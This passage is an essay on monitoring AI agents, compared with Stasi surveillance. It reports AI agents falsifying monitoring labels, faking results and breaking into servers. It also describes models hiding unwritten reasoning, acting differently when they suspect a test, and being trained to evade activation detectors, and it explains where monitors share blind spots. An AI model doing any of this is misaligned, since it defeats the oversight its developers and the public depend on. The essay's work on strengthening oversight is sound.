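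People will keep making some decisions because companies want them to. OpenAI reported in September that people still decided which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. A company could let a program pause an agent, but its leaders would still have to decide whether a model that keeps being paused is safe to use.

### Monitors that share the agents' faults

In an online discussion of OpenAI's March 2026 monitor, one commenter asked why a company would trust its latest model to watch copies of itself, since a model that began to scheme might decide not to report them. An OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a risk the company needed to measure. But he thought it made sense for now to use the strongest models as monitors, because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. A monitor with that obsession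 has no obvious reason to protect another agent.

His answer is reasonable as long as the main problem is overeager work. But a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026 includes case studies of frontier models that falsified labels for AI monitoring. Case studies can't show how common this is, but these are enough to show that a developer should test its AI reviewers for honesty as well as accuracy.

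Adding older models as extra monitors, as OpenAI does, helps only if the monitors miss different things. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if they share a blind spot covering 10% of bad cases, and their other misses are independent, all three miss that 10% plus about 0.1% from the rest. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring the total below 10%.

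Older models may have different blind spots, but they may also be less able to follow what a newer agent is doing. Smaller models can inherit faults from a larger one if developers trained them on its outputs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) suggests a monitor that uses a different source of evidence, the activity inside the model. Such a monitor can help even if it misses a great deal, provided it doesn't depend on what the agents wrote.

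### Thoughts that never reach the log

Even an AI reviewer that reads everything an agent writes can't see reasoning the agent didn't write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing worry at Anthropic that monitors will catch less by reading outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

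Researchers are therefore trying to read the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one tool for doing this. One AI model turns a snapshot of the monitored model's activity into a short English description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which encourages informative descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but had not mentioned it.

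An earlier Anthropic experiment, which Henry describes, shows why unspoken beliefs matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios under some settings, although the ordinary test had suggested a rate of zero. This was not a sign of a hidden plot, since its predecessor misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any interference.

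According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Both parts of the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built start as copies of the watched model, so the tool may not be fully independent of that model. Other researchers have trained models to evade simpler detectors of internal activity, although this required access to the detector or control over the training.

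People who favour heavy monitoring reply that no single layer has to work alone. To hide a plan, an agent would every time have to keep it out of its written reasoning, its commands, the network's records and its own internal activity. That is a good reason to build the other layers now, while models still reveal much of their reasoning, but not to let AI reviewers replace the people who check them.

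### Where AI developers have the advantage

AI reviewers are one of several advantages that AI developers have over the Stasi. The Stasi could double its number of informers in two years, but each new one needed an officer to recruit and meet them. An AI developer can start a thousand more copies of a reviewer within minutes. The copies all have the same blind spots, however, so adding more of them increases how much output can be reviewed but doesn't catch the kinds of problems that one copy would miss.

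Developers also have better records than the Stasi did. An informer reported only what he noticed and was willing to tell his officer, while a log records each command whether or not anyone thought it important at the time. Logs have gaps, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked a few results, but investigators can reconstruct events from logs in far more detail than Stasi officers could from informers' reports.

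A developer can also replay a case by putting the agent back at the point just before it broke a rule, running it a hundred times, and then changing one instruction to see whether the behaviour stops. The Stasi could not find out whether a dissident would have acted differently under other conditions. Replays are imperfect because a model may act differently each time and outside websites may have changed. The developer must also have kept the model. As Henry points out, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A developer should therefore keep a working copy of each model for at least as long as it keeps that model's logs.

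Finally, a developer can retrain a faulty model and change every copy at once. The Stasi tried to change its critics' behaviour through prison, blackmail and ruined careers, often without changing their minds. Retraining may also fail, or only teach the model to hide its intentions, but a developer can test the new version before using it.

### Where they have a harder job

The volume of AI output is far greater. An officer in Perleberg received about 17 reports a month from informers. If the developer in the running example divided its trajectories equally among 13 reviewers, each would receive about 770,000 a month, roughly 45,000 times as many. The comparison makes sense only because machines can screen the trajectories.

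AI developers also have far less time to respond than the Stasi did. Stasi officers could spend a year on a false accusation against a cleaning lady, and most of the opposition groups they watched took months to organise anything. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private code within three days. A weekly review meeting would be too slow to stop a break-in like that, so the developer has to let software pause agents before anyone has read the log.

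Very many agents may also act at the same time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. East Germany had 16 million people, whose views differed on most things until late 1989. Many agents run on the same few models, so a situation that leads one agent to break a rule may lead thousands of others to break it at the same time. Random audits are good at catching such widespread faults, but they help only if reviewers read the sample before the fault does its damage.

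### What AI reviewers do not change

Buying more computing does not give a company's leaders more time. Erich Honecker received dozens of accurate reports in 1989 and did little with them, and an AI system that produced ten times as many would not have helped him. Executives can take warnings more seriously than he did. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will cost the company sales, which makes it more convincing than a promise. It is much less clear how far reports from monitoring influenced the decision.

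People at AI companies also have reasons to give their superiors good news, especially just before a release. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, which could make its reports franker than a nervous manager's. But people write its instructions, set the threshold for an alert and decide which findings to pass on. A manager who wants fewer alarms can get them by changing one sentence in the instructions, and the report will look as objective as before.

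Fixed categories may be the hardest of the Stasi's problems to escape. An AI reviewer can describe anything odd in its own words, and a developer can search all its old logs again overnight under a new heading, which the Stasi could not have done with 39 million index cards. But open-ended searches are expensive and noisy. Congdon got cleaner results with far fewer tokens when an agent wrote a fixed plan for ordinary software to follow than when it looked around freely. Developers who want cheap monitoring will be drawn to fixed plans, but a fixed plan covers only what its writer thought of. They should spend some of the money saved on human and AI reviewers who work without a checklist.

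### Watching citizens and watching software

The two kinds of monitoring are morally very different. The Stasi watched people to keep a dictatorship in power, and it ruined many of their lives. A company that reads its agents' logs is checking its own product, and it has a duty to other people to do so. On current evidence, an agent loses nothing comparable when someone reads its reasoning.

But agents work for people, so their logs can contain private information such as a patient's test results, a customer's contract or an employee's complaint about her boss. Tools that read a model's internal activity could expose more than the user typed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that theirs revealed traits the model had inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation.

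AI reviewers can protect privacy by reducing the number of logs that staff have to open. But they also remove a practical barrier that once protected ordinary people. The Stasi needed an officer to read each report and a clerk to file it, so it could never watch everyone closely. With different instructions, the same system that looks for misbehaving agents could look for signs of political dissent. At the prices assumed above, a small model could search 10 million conversations this way for about $46,000.

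A developer should therefore control changes to the monitor's instructions as strictly as it controls access to the logs. It could require two people from different departments to approve each change, keep every past version, and let an outside auditor read them all. The instructions should cover only what agents do and clear misuse by users, such as attempts to build weapons. Before a case goes to a person, the reviewing model can replace names and personal details with placeholders, and the person can see the originals only by recording a reason. These rules will slow some investigations slightly, but they give users reason to believe that the company is monitoring its software rather than them.
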